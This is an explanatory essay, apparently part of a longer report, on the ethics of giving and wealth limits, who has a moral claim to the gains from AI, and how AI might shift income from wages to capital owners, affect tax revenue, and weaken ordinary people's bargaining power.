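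Rules based on income can miss the largest fortunes. A founder with a salary of $100,000 and $1 billion in shares would tithe $10,000. Islamic tradition instead requires Muslims whose wealth exceeds a minimum to give a fortieth of it each year, with different rates for some assets. At the basic rate, the same founder would owe $25 million.

Robeyns now states her limits in terms of wealth too. Her 2024 book sets an ethical limit of around €1 million per person, which people should observe voluntarily, and a political limit of around €10 million (Damborenea and Brouwer, 2024, *Review of Ingrid Robeyns' Limitarianism*). Someone who saves $100,000 a year would reach the ethical limit in 10 years and the political limit in 100, ignoring investment returns. Someone who saves nearly all of a $50 million income would pass both within three months.

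The case for the ceiling is that money above it adds nothing to its owner's flourishing, so taking that money does the owner no morally significant harm. Unlike Singer's strong principle, the ceiling still lets people spend on piano lessons and foreign holidays. But it is hard to believe that a dollar matters just below the ceiling and not at all just above it, and Damborenea and Brouwer point out that the €10 million figure is a guess. A steeply rising scale would keep most of the ceiling's appeal without such a sharp cutoff.

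### How much can morality demand?

The most familiar objection to Singer is that he asks too much. If this means only that hardly anybody lives this way, he can fairly answer that what people do can't show what they ought to do. The philosopher Garrett Cullity has a better argument, which Murphy and Driver (2007) discuss in *The moral demands of affluence*. We save people's lives largely so that they can have friendships and projects of their own. If it were wrong for the helper to have these things, the helper would have no good reason to secure them for anyone else.

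This is a strong argument against constant sacrifice as an ideal for everyone. Singer could still reply that although friendships and projects are good for the helper too, they matter less than a stranger's survival while the emergency lasts.

Several philosophers have proposed intermediate positions. Richard Miller would let people spend what they need to pursue the goals they care about most, including the occasional stylish jacket. Cullity would allow spending on friendship and music but not on fashion. Brad Hooker thinks people should help others until their sacrifices, added up over time, become significant. All three agree with Singer that affluent people are wrong to give nothing or only a trivial sum.

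These limits protect much of a $50,000 income but very little of a $50 million one. A person with the larger income could spend $1 million a year on music, travel and friends and still give away 98%. The objection is a good reason not to expect comparable sacrifice from ordinary earners, but it gives little reason to reject high rates of giving for the highest earners.

Singer asks the public to give less than he thinks he ought to give himself. Few people would follow a standard that took them to the edge of poverty, so he recommends the level of giving that he expects to raise the most money. If the top half of American taxpayers had followed his scale in 2016, they would have given $604 billion, including $556 billion from the top tenth. The $604 billion is close to what Americans gave to all causes in 2025, but under Singer's proposal all of it would go to the world's poorest people.

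### Family and compatriots

Hardly anyone blames parents for feeding their own children first. The MIT philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson said that a father who cared no more about his own children's lives than about anyone else's was "a defective parent". She was commenting on Zell Kravinsky, an American property investor who had given away most of his fortune. He later went back into property and bought his family a larger home, partly because he didn't want to become estranged from his children.

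Singer accepts that parents should meet their own children's basic needs before those of strangers, but not that they may buy their children luxuries first. The objection that family comes first, like the demandingness objection, weakens as income rises, because a child's basic needs don't cost a hundred times more in a family that is a hundred times richer.

Singer gives compatriots no special priority, except where donors can judge or deliver help better close to home. The best argument for favouring them is that people who pay the same taxes and obey the same laws have helped to make one another prosperous. That may justify a health service that puts citizens first, but it doesn't obviously justify spending $2,041 on extra comforts at home when, according to an estimate Singer cites from the charity evaluator GiveWell, the same sum could prevent a death from malaria.

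### When other people don't give

Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, dismisses the complaint about excessive demands as little more than an affirmation of the status quo. He objects instead that Singer's principle is unfair, because it requires people who do their part to also do the part of those who refuse.

Singer tests this by imagining ten children drowning in a pond with ten adults beside it. Five adults rescue one child each, and the other five walk away. Murphy thinks that a rescuer who then leaves the remaining children to drown shows an "appalling character" but has done nothing wrong. Singer replies that the children would then be better off if the five who left had been rocks, because with only five adults at the pond, each rescuer's fair share would have been two children.

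*Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) adds that the needy shouldn't have to suffer for other people's failures either, and that they stand to lose far more than the donor does. The rescuers have a fair complaint against the adults who left, but not against the children. Fairness may still limit how much extra a person must do. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who shares Murphy's view, says he can't be required to "derail" his life to make up for others, but saving a second child from a shallow pond wouldn't derail it.

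Under Murphy's rule, when one person makes a fortune, everyone else's fair share oddly falls, even if that person gives nothing. As more people become affluent, each person's duty could keep shrinking while the need remains unmet.

### Giving or investing

A rich person might say that building a company does more good than giving money away. Singer accepts a version of this argument for whole countries. If a country gave away 40% of its income, its economy might shrink so much that it gave less in total than it would at 25%. If its income were 100 when it gave 25%, its income at 40% would have to be below 62.5 for this to happen. Singer called the matter academic because rich countries in 1972 considered 1% an acceptable level of aid, and it remains academic today.

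Donors can also invest now and give later. Waiting does more good than giving now only if their money grows faster than the cost of helping. At a 5% return, $1,000 becomes about $2,650 in 20 years. If the cost of saving a life rises by 3% a year, the later gift saves almost 50% more lives. If the cost rises by 7% a year, it saves about 30% fewer. The cost could well rise that fast as the cheapest ways to save lives run out, and a donor who waits may also lose interest in giving.

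Singer wants aid to take whatever form works best, and usually prefers agricultural development to food relief. An investment that raised poor people's incomes could therefore satisfy the duty, but spending the money on luxuries for oneself could not.

Incentives are a more serious problem for Robeyns's ceiling if governments enforce it. Someone who could earn $500,000 may stop at $200,000 if the state takes everything above that, leaving no excess to redistribute. A 60% tax on the excess would raise $180,000 if the person kept working. Robeyns has since accepted that such disincentives might weaken the case for a hard political limit, though not the ethical one. *Limitarianism and Capitalism* (Robeyns 2025) describes the limit as an ideal worth pursuing even if no society fully achieves it.

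### Can charity stand in for justice?

Even donors who give away nearly everything still choose who benefits, which the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie considered an advantage. In *Wealth* (1889), now known as *The Gospel of Wealth*, he argued that rich men should live modestly, provide moderately for their dependants and treat the rest of their wealth as a trust fund for the community. He thought they should manage it themselves, because they could do more for the poor than the poor "would or could do for themselves". He did not want to change the laws that allowed such fortunes, but wrote that a man who kept his fortune until death "dies disgraced".

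Carnegie's rule would take about as much from the person with $50 million as Robeyns's ceiling. But the beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a trustee who neglects them, and the poor could not sue Carnegie. *The Gospel According to Andrew* recounts that when Carnegie gave a library to New Castle, Pennsylvania, local trade unionists protested that the "sweat and blood" of thousands of workers had built it. If an employer underpays workers by $1 million and then gives their town a $1 million library, the employer's giving ratio rises, but the workers have lost money they could have spent as they chose.

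Thomas Aquinas, whom Singer quotes, held that the rich owe their surplus to the poor by natural right. On that view, giving it away is closer to paying a debt than to generosity. John Rawls and Robert Nozick disagreed over a separate question, whether the rich are entitled to their wealth.

The political scientist Rob Reich objects in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is a form of private power that the public helps pay for. The tax deduction described earlier covers a share of each gift equal to the donor's tax rate, so the richest donors get the largest subsidy for the causes they choose. Reich puts the annual cost of the American deduction at roughly $60 billion, according to Stanford Magazine's *The Problem with Philanthropy*. Some of that money subsidizes parents in wealthy suburbs who donate to their own children's schools.

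Foundations trouble him more, because nobody can vote them out and no competitor can put them out of business. More than 90% of the roughly 100,000 American private foundations had no website when he spoke to Stanford News for *Stanford scholar addresses the problems with philanthropy*. The association of donors whose figures appeared earlier disputes the charge of plutocracy in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Plutocrats or Pluralists?*

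Reich would keep foundations. He thinks they can be useful to a democracy when they pay for long-term experiments, and that small donations from many people can spread power over the arts, education and science. The tax deduction for donations is harder to defend on these grounds, since it gives the most help to people who already have the most influence.

Charity can still reach people whom governments neglect. Singer saw no evidence that refusing to give would push the state to act, and thought people should both give and campaign for more public aid. But recipients of charity depend on a donor's continued goodwill and can't insist on help as they could if they had a legal right to it.

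Robeyns would let rich people meet part of their obligation through gifts to non-governmental organisations, if these proved more effective than governments. This is hard to reconcile with her other main argument for a ceiling, that great wealth undermines political equality. Rich people can fund candidates, buy media companies, pay for think tanks and threaten to move their firms abroad, and Robeyns doubts that campaign-finance laws can do enough to stop them. A donor who gives away $49.8 million a year has little left for luxuries but still decides which organisations grow.

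## Who has a claim to the gains from new technology

Singer's argument for giving holds even if rich people fully own their money. But if part of a fortune rightly belongs to other people, they are entitled to it whether or not they are poor. Ownership is especially hard to settle for new technology, because inventors draw on public money, other people's knowledge and sometimes other people's data.

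### What the makers can claim

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that people own themselves and therefore their labour. They come to own an unclaimed thing by mixing their labour with it. Someone who gathers acorns in a forest owns them, provided there is "enough, and as good" left for others. By the same reasoning, a company that writes the code, cleans the data and trains an AI model owns the model and the income from it.

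The American philosopher Robert Nozick, who was broadly sympathetic to Locke, asked why mixing your labour with something should make you the owner of all of it. If he poured a can of tomato juice into the sea, he would lose the juice without gaining the sea. Locke's best answer is that labour creates nearly all the value of useful goods, which he put at nine-tenths or even 99%. But that answer supports writers' claims as much as AI companies', because the text in a training set is already the product of somebody's labour.

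In *Collective ownership of AI* (2024), the political theorist Markus Furendal considers a defence of AI companies that likens a developer copying the internet to a firm building a hydroelectric plant on a stream. The firm owns the electricity, and the water flows on for anyone else who wants to build a plant. Furendal replies that good human writing may never again be so easy to collect, because AI-generated text is filling the internet and news sites are losing the income that paid for journalism. If so, the first developers haven't left "as good" a supply for latecomers, as Locke's condition requires. But AI models have improved greatly since 2024, so any shortage hasn't held developers back much.

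Nozick's own argument, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is about exchange. He starts with whatever distribution of money the reader thinks is just. A million fans then each pay an extra 25 cents to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. Because the fans owned that money and chose to spend it this way, Nozick concludes that the new distribution is also just, and that taxing Chamberlain to restore the old one violates his rights. An AI company with millions of willing subscribers seems to be in the same position.

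But the conclusion holds only if the seller came by its product fairly, and Nozick himself thought people should correct past injustices in how property was acquired. Authors sued the AI company Anthropic for downloading pirated books. The judge accepted training as fair use but treated downloads from pirate sites differently, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Settlement Resets Balance of Power for Content Creators* (2025). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before costs, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*. A follower of Nozick could support that payment and still oppose taxing the company further.

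Many people would defend a founder's fortune by saying that the founder deserves it. If reward should match contribution, and a new technology helps millions of people, its inventor deserves a great deal. But the contribution is hard to measure. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on the same day in 1876. Without Bell, people would probably have had telephones at about the same time. Similarly, if a rival would have released an equally good AI model six months later, the first company's contribution was to make such a model available six months sooner. One can reply that effort and risk deserve a reward even when somebody else was close behind, but that gives no way to decide how large the reward should be.

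The argument from incentives is that if innovators couldn't profit, they would innovate less and everyone would be worse off, so society should let them keep enough to carry on, whether or not they deserve it. That amount has to cover failures as well as successes. *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation*, from the think tank ITIF, reports that only 13.8% of drugs that enter clinical trials win American approval. Each success must therefore pay for about seven attempts.

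This argument justifies only the smallest reward that keeps people innovating, and fame also motivates some of them, as *The returns from innovation* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, notes. Defenders of large fortunes can answer that investors back risky companies for the small chance of an enormous gain, so a tax on supposedly unneeded profits would still deter some of them.

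### How much innovators keep

In 2004 the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations. He compared productivity growth with profits in nonfarm businesses between 1948 and 2001. Profits barely rose with productivity, which suggested that innovators had not captured most of the benefit. He concluded that they kept about 7% of it at first, and that this share shrank by about 20% a year as rivals copied them.

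Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society indefinitely. The innovator gets $7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that. If we discount future money at 9% a year, the innovator's total is about 2.2% of society's.

This result doesn't safely support either defenders of innovators, who can say that innovators already give away 98% of the value they create, or advocates of higher taxes, who can say that larger rewards may be unnecessary because people innovated for 2.2% of the value. The estimate is an average over many small improvements that rivals could easily copy, and it doesn't show which members of the public received the other 98%.

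AI companies may keep a much larger share of the gains. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) presents a model in which a small lead in capability lets a company price its rivals out and take the whole market. The inputs to AI are also hard to copy. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026) argues that whoever controls data, computing power, expertise and energy controls AI. If innovators kept 30% at first and that share shrank by only 5% a year, they would keep about 19% in the calculation above, instead of 2.2%.

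According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), however, AI firms' revenue so far is probably only a small part of the value they create, though good data on this are lacking. Nordhaus's figure could prove roughly right for AI if competition stays fierce.

### What society can claim

In *UBI and Flat Tax*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued that people in rich countries earn many times more than people in poor ones because they have access to social capital, not because they work many times harder. He used the term mainly for stored knowledge, including knowledge of how to run companies and governments. He saw no moral basis for a right to inherit social capital, so he regarded it as the joint property of everyone in society.

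Simon thought that social capital produces at least 90% of income in rich countries, which could morally justify a 90% flat tax. He suggested 70% would be enough in the United States. Half the revenue would pay for all existing government programmes, and the other half would give every inhabitant about $8,000 a year. By his rough guess, earners would still keep three times what they had really earned.

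Alperovitz and Daly (2008), in *Unjust Deserts*, also attribute up to 90% of current output to a collective inheritance. According to The American Prospect's piece of the same title, they cite the investor Warren Buffett's remark about what he would have earned in Bangladesh. With the same talent and effort, he would have made a tiny fraction of his fortune there, so they ask why we should think of that fortune as mostly his.

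Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice*, replies that this misapplies the concept of justice and that the redistributive conclusion doesn't follow. A separate problem is that output's dependence on inherited knowledge doesn't determine what share of that output society should own. A software engineer's output might fall by 90% without inherited knowledge and would fall by 100% without the engineer. Contributions measured this way add up to 190%, so they can't be used as ownership shares.

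Simon argues that Americans have unequal access to inherited knowledge, because families and other privileged circles pass on much of what is useful. This answers the objection that all Americans inherit the same knowledge, so it can't explain why one is richer than another. His answer seems right and supports a substantial common claim, but nobody has a good way to turn that claim into a percentage.

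A claim based on natural resources is narrower and easier to quantify. In *Agrarian Justice*, written in the 1790s, Thomas Paine argued that the earth was originally everyone's common property. Farmers rightly own their improvements to it, but they didn't make the land, so they owe the community a ground-rent. He proposed collecting it by taking a tenth of estates at death, and another tenth where there were no direct heirs. In England this would raise about £5.7 million a year, enough to pay £15 to people reaching 21 and £10 a year to everyone over 50. He insisted that the payments were "not charity but a right".

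Paine's argument for taxing land applies less to AI companies, because they use rather little of it. But he also proposed taxing personal property, reasoning that nobody could get rich alone on an island, and that argument applies to software as well as to physical goods. Like the inherited-knowledge argument, though, it doesn't settle how much people owe society for its help.

In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), the American economist Henry George limited the public's claim to the value of land. When a city grows around an empty plot, the plot's value rises although its owner has done nothing. George wanted the state to take the full rent of land and abolish taxes on work and capital. On his view, a city could claim the rise in land values around a successful AI company's offices, but not the company's profits from its model. A position that competitors can't reproduce may be the closest thing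 to land in the AI industry, but extending George's tax to it would require separating that advantage from the company's own work.

Taxpayers have a further claim if they paid for the research. *The Undeserving Rich*, in Dollars & Sense, describes how federal programmes supported computing, jet aircraft and the basic science behind many drugs, and Furendal notes that universities built most notable AI models until the mid-2010s. A private investor who had funded early work on this scale would expect a return. The usual objection is that the government published the results for anyone to use, asked for no share, and already gets its return through ordinary taxes and better products. That objection is fairly persuasive for old grants, but governments can ask for shares or royalties before they make new ones.

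John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people don't deserve their natural talents or the families they are born into, so they should judge the rules of society as if they didn't know which position they would occupy. He thought they would then accept inequalities only if these made the worst-off people as well off as possible. He called this the difference principle, and it doesn't require tracing who contributed what. It allows large profits when they are needed to get a useful technology built, and supports taxing the rest if the money does more for the poor.

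Nozick objected that Rawls treats wealth as though it fell from the sky, even though particular people made it and already have claims to it. Rawls could answer that what makers may keep has always depended on laws about patents, contracts and tax, and that his principle is a way of choosing those laws. This answer is good for patents, which exist only by law, but less convincing for a person's own work.

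### Writers, displaced workers and people at risk

People who wrote the text used to train AI models have a more direct complaint against AI companies than society at large does. Developers need this text and took most of it without paying, so the writers can ask for a share of the proceeds.

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. They deliberately kept the estimate low by assuming that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a novel would cost $150. Even so, the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models, and more than $10 billion for many recent ones. This measures the labour involved, not what the text adds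 to a model's profits. Nobody would pay to rewrite the whole internet, and most of the people who wrote it did so for other reasons.

Dividing the money is also difficult. Weyl and Castro Fernandez, in *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, suggest using figures that developers already have. Scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more data and computing power, would show how much of its value comes from data. The mix of sources that developers choose would show how to divide that share. If data accounted for 30% of a model's value and journalism for a tenth of the data's value, journalists would get 3%. But companies can manipulate payments that depend on tracing each author's influence. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) shows that they can use ordinary further training to shift the measured credit to copyright-free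 text while still benefiting from the authors' work.

Furendal distinguishes artists from ordinary internet users. Image generators often imitated the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski, who could reasonably ask for a licence fee. But an ordinary user's posts and clicks are worth almost nothing until a company combines them with everyone else's. Furendal therefore treats most data as a digital commons, which gives everyone a claim, including people who never wrote anything online. He acknowledges that this establishes only a right to compensation, which taxes could pay for. But he thinks shared ownership may be easier to defend politically, because citizens would collect dividends on their own property.

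According to RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), Anthropic's leaders discussed a similar idea in 2021, when an internal memo proposed giving data producers equity in a model in proportion to their contributions. No AI company has done this.

Paying creators for training data can also speed up their replacement by AI. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells both human work and AI-generated content. Without payment for data, the platform has to make sure a weaker creator keeps selling, or she will leave and take her data with her. Once she receives a share of AI revenue, she will stay anyway, so the platform raises the price of human work and her customers switch to AI. She earns more but loses her buyers, and consumers are worse off. Creators who value the work itself may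 find the money a poor substitute.

Displaced workers needn't have written anything to have a claim. If a technology makes most people richer by destroying the value of some people's skills, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, so it seems unfair to leave the losers with the whole loss. But people don't normally have a right to keep their customers. Electric lighting ruined candle makers, and few people think they should have been compensated. New jobs also appear. A speaker in Chicago Booth's *What Drives Gender Gaps at Work?* points out that farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, without leaving the rest idle. The other speaker replies that the Luddites, the English textile workers who attacked machines in the 1810s, were right that the machines made their skills less valuable. The new jobs went largely to later generations.

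Displaced workers have the strongest claim to a share of the gains when their own output trained the system that replaced them. Other displaced workers have a stronger case for payment from a public scheme than from a single company, because many users share the gains and it is hard to prove which model replaced a particular worker. Lost earnings are the natural measure of how much each worker should receive, which would give an established translator more than one who had just started.

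People endangered by a new technology have a claim to its gains even if they never lose a job to it. If a company subjects others to a serious risk that they didn't accept, and keeps the profits, it seems to owe them something. RadicalxChange argues for public ownership partly on the grounds that society bears AI's risks without sharing the gains. Drivers also put strangers at risk without asking, but they impose similar risks on one another, and nearly everyone benefits from roads. Most of the people AI companies put at risk don't pose a similar risk to those companies.

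Even so, money is an odd remedy for a danger that could kill the people it is meant to compensate. The danger is a better argument for safety rules, compulsory insurance or a public right to refuse. Giving the public shares could even weaken its resistance to risk. Participants at a RadicalxChange discussion worried that people with a stake in AI might stop objecting to how companies use it.

### Dividing $100 billion

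Suppose a company trains a model on public text and earns $100 billion in profit over the model's lifetime. Developing such a model costs $10 billion and only one attempt in five succeeds, so the profit must cover the $40 billion spent on four failed attempts elsewhere. The model also lowers the earnings of 100,000 workers by $20,000 each per year for ten years. These figures are invented, and the table ignores existing taxes.

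| Basis of the claim | Who benefits | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locke's labour theory | The company, and perhaps writers | All of it, but no number for the writers' part | Ownership |
| Nozick's free exchange | The company | $100 billion, less redress for anything it took wrongly | Ownership, with compensation |
| Desert | Whoever made the difference | No number | Unclear |
| Incentives | The company | At least $40 billion | Limit on tax |
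| Inherited knowledge | Everyone in the country | $90 billion in principle, or $70 billion at Simon's practical rate | Tax |
| Paine's common property | Young adults and people over 50 | $10 billion if the owners leave it all to their children | Tax on estates |
| George's land rent | The community | Land rent only, so no number | Tax |
| Public research | Taxpayers | No number without an agreed share | Ownership or royalties |
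| Rawls's difference principle | The worst-off | Up to $60 billion | Tax |
| Training data | Writers | $10 billion at minimum-wage writing costs | Compensation or ownership |
| Displacement | Workers who lost income | $20 billion | Compensation |
| Imposed risk | Everyone exposed | Depends on the danger | Safety rules, insurance or ownership |

Rawls's figure comes from the same calculation as the incentive argument. A 60% tax leaves the company with the $40 billion it needs to build the model. At 70%, nobody would build it, and the poor would get nothing from it. In practice, no government knows the highest tax rate at which a company would still build the model. Rawls would also count what poor people gain from using it.

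The amount owed for imposed risk depends heavily on the probability of death. American regulators value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million per death, a one-in-a-million chance of killing each of 340 million Americans would cost $3.4 billion. A one-in-10,000 chance would cost $340 billion, far more than the model earns, and a company that had to pay that in advance wouldn't build the model.

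The writers' $10 billion, divided equally among 200 million people, comes to $50 each, which is a good reason to pay prominent authors individually and put the rest into something shared. The displaced workers would get $200,000 each. But if the model displaced a million people instead of 100,000, their losses would reach $200 billion, and only a tax on everyone who gained from the technology could cover that.

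Several of these claims are compatible. The company could keep its $40 billion, pay writers $10 billion and displaced workers $20 billion, and still leave $30 billion for everyone else. Nozick would object to most of that, and Simon would think the public got too little.

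## How AI could change who receives income and who can demand a share

A translator displaced by AI may have a good moral claim to part of an AI company's profits but no way to make the company pay. Most people have received a share of past growth because employers needed their work, governments needed their taxes and sometimes their military service, and politicians in democracies needed their votes.

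If advanced AI replaces workers, less income would go to wages and more to the owners of the machines, who are relatively few. Governments that mainly tax wages would then lose revenue, and workers who are no longer needed would gain little by striking. Economists disagree about nearly all of these steps.

### From wages to ownership

Machines have mostly raised wages so far because somebody has to work with them. As owners accumulate equipment, each extra piece earns less, and each worker who can use it becomes more valuable. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from late 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that this has kept inequality from rising indefinitely as the rich save and invest.

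Economists describe how easily firms can swap labour for capital with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard model, if capital per worker rises by a factor of k, the ratio of capital income to labour income is multiplied by:

k^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose owners receive 40% of income and workers 60%, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the owners' share falls to about 6%. If σ is 1 it stays at 40%, and if σ is 2 it rises to 68%. (In practice inventors keep finding ways to save labour, which has stopped the owners' share from collapsing.)

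Albrecht points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, are well below 1. Trammell and Patel agree, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. But those estimates are based on machines that needed people to run them. If robots could do everything workers do, including building more robots, owners could keep adding them without running short of workers, and the owners' share of income would climb towards 100%.

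Income inequality would depend on who owned the machines. The Gini coefficient for American incomes before redistribution is 42, and for wealth it is 75. If all income came from capital and everybody held the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 75. But poorer families' wealth is mostly in houses, which would gain little from automation, while ownership of company shares has a Gini coefficient above 90. Trammell and Patel give 95 as an example of where the income coefficient might end up. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 63, in South Africa in 2014.

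The gap could then keep widening because rich people save more and have access to better investments. Trammell and Patel also expect foundations and charitable trusts to receive a growing share of income, especially those that spend slowly. If an American foundation's assets earned 30% a year, it could meet the 5% spending rule by giving away a sixth of its income and still grow by a quarter every year.

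Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* reports that Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, finds this future contradictory and doubts that today's property laws would survive in a world where AI does everything. This is a good objection to predictions about who will own the galaxy in 2200, but it is less help to someone who loses a job in 2030, when property laws will probably be much the same as now.

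### What happens to tax revenue

The average OECD country raises about half its tax revenue from labour and another 30% from consumption, according to the economics column *Free Exchange*. The example below shows what happens to a government that keeps taxing wages at 30% and capital income at 10%.

| | Before AI | Labour share halves, no growth | Labour share halves, economy doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
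| National income | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 70 | 140 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| Tax on capital income | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Total revenue | 22 | 16 | 32 |
| Revenue as a share of income | 22% | 16% | 16% |

Without growth, the government loses more than a quarter of its revenue just as more people need support. To recover it, the government would have to raise the tax rate on capital income from 10% to almost 19%. If the economy doubles, the government has 45% more to spend, but public spending falls as a share of national income.

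Raising the tax on wages works only up to a point, since people work less as the rate rises. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a government could collect this way:

maximum wage-tax revenue ÷ national output = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how strongly people cut their work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, wage taxes can raise at most 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and under 10% when it is 10%. American taxes of all kinds come to about 25% of GDP. At a labour share of 30%, wage taxes alone could barely raise that much, and the rate would have to be about 83%.

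Consumption taxes would keep raising revenue for longer, because owners also spend money. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the United States, where consumption is about two-thirds of income, could replace all its taxes with a 37.5% tax on consumption. They also consider a later stage in which AI systems use most resources for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more AI. If human consumption fell to a third of income, raising the same revenue would require a 75% tax, and if it fell to a tenth, a 250% tax.

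In both calculations, the income would still exist, and governments could tax it through new taxes on capital or on AI itself. But they would have to choose to do so, whereas today's wage taxes raise money without a new decision.

### When employers and governments no longer need people

A strike works because the employer loses output. If software can take over the strikers' work within hours, the employer loses very little. Partial automation has less predictable effects. If AI does nine-tenths of the work and people do a tenth that nothing else can do, those few workers can still stop production, so they may bargain for very high pay. The people who used to do the other nine-tenths have no bargaining power.

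*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this argument to whole societies. Companies serve ordinary people partly because those people have wages to spend. Governments provide schools and roads partly because productive citizens pay taxes, and they tolerate protest partly because they can't run an army or a civil service without public cooperation. If AI makes this participation unnecessary, people could gradually lose influence without any machine seizing power. The losses may reinforce one another, since owners who gain economic power can use it to shape laws and public opinion in ways that help them gain more.

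This argument about incentives doesn't establish how fast they would change behaviour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people lose power. During the transition, though, millions of people would still have votes and many would still have jobs that matter, so they could slow the process or bargain over its terms. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the collapse of democratic and egalitarian institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

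### What oil states can and can't show

Some governments already get much of their money without needing many workers. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare them with future governments financed by AI companies. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A ruler who can sell oil has little financial reason to educate the population. Drago and Laine think an AI-financed government would have even less, because oil still takes some people to extract and eventually runs out.

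Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how much the outcome can vary. Both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Oman built up public services, and its child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small circle around the president kept the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

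Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, attribute such differences to threats to the ruler. Oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they fear revolt, much as European elites widened the vote out of the same fear. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from an AI-rich autocrat, who could use surveillance and autonomous drones to suppress an uprising cheaply.

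Norway is a counterexample. It put its oil money into a public wealth fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and Norwegians have some of the highest living standards in the world. But Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Research by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, suggests that this order matters. Most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

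That before-and-after evidence is more useful than a list of poor countries with large mines, since bad government may have come first. The Democratic Republic of Congo, another of Drago and Laine's examples, has mineral wealth but has also had decades of war and authoritarian rule. Judging by the evidence from oil discoveries, an established democracy such as the United States starts out closer to Norway than to Equatorial Guinea.

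Norway is only a partial test of the theory. Oil provides only about 30% of its government's revenue, and most Norwegian adults work and pay taxes, so the state has always depended on them. Oil is also easier to tax than AI, because a company can't move an oilfield to another country. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. They would take a rise in corporate taxes' share of revenue, from the 2022 OECD average of 11.5% towards Norway's level or Saudi Arabia's 75%, as a sign that the curse had begun.

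### Why people might share in the gains anyway

Workers' income can rise even as their share of the economy falls, if the economy grows enough. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Alex Tabarrok calculates how much money would have to go to American workers after ten years to leave them, as a group, no worse off than they would have been without AI. He assumes that without AI, output per person would grow by 2% a year and workers would receive 60% of output.

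| Scenario | Annual growth | Labour share after ten years | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces relatively few tasks | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP |
| AI also creates new work for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| AI displaces three-quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP |

In the last scenario, GDP would be more than twice what it would have been without AI, so 28% of it would match what workers would otherwise have earned. Tabarrok adds that the government could provide much of the compensation by cutting payroll taxes, which are about 6% of American GDP, and raising consumption taxes.

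This is a convincing answer to the fear that a falling labour share must make workers poorer, but it sets a low standard for sharing. With the transfer, workers in the third scenario receive 28% of national income instead of 60%. Restoring their old share would take 37% of GDP. There are also large differences among workers that the totals don't show, as Tabarrok acknowledges, and a payroll-tax cut does nothing for someone who no longer earns a wage.

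Competition could spread the gains too. If an AI tutor costs $1 an hour to run and one company controls the market, it might charge $10. If five rivals offer equally good tutors, the price should fall towards $1, and families would keep most of the $9 difference. Trammell and Patel describe a desert in which a few people own all the oases. When each owner digs more wells, water becomes so cheap that the owners' combined income falls, while everyone who drinks it gains. Nordhaus estimates that innovators have kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, which suggests that most inventions have worked this way.

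Lower prices mainly help people who have some income to spend. Competition limits how much an AI developer can take as profit, but it doesn't guarantee that people will still earn wages. Even if no AI company could overcharge, the owners of robots and data centres would still earn an ordinary return on them, and that return could make up most of national income if robots replaced most workers.

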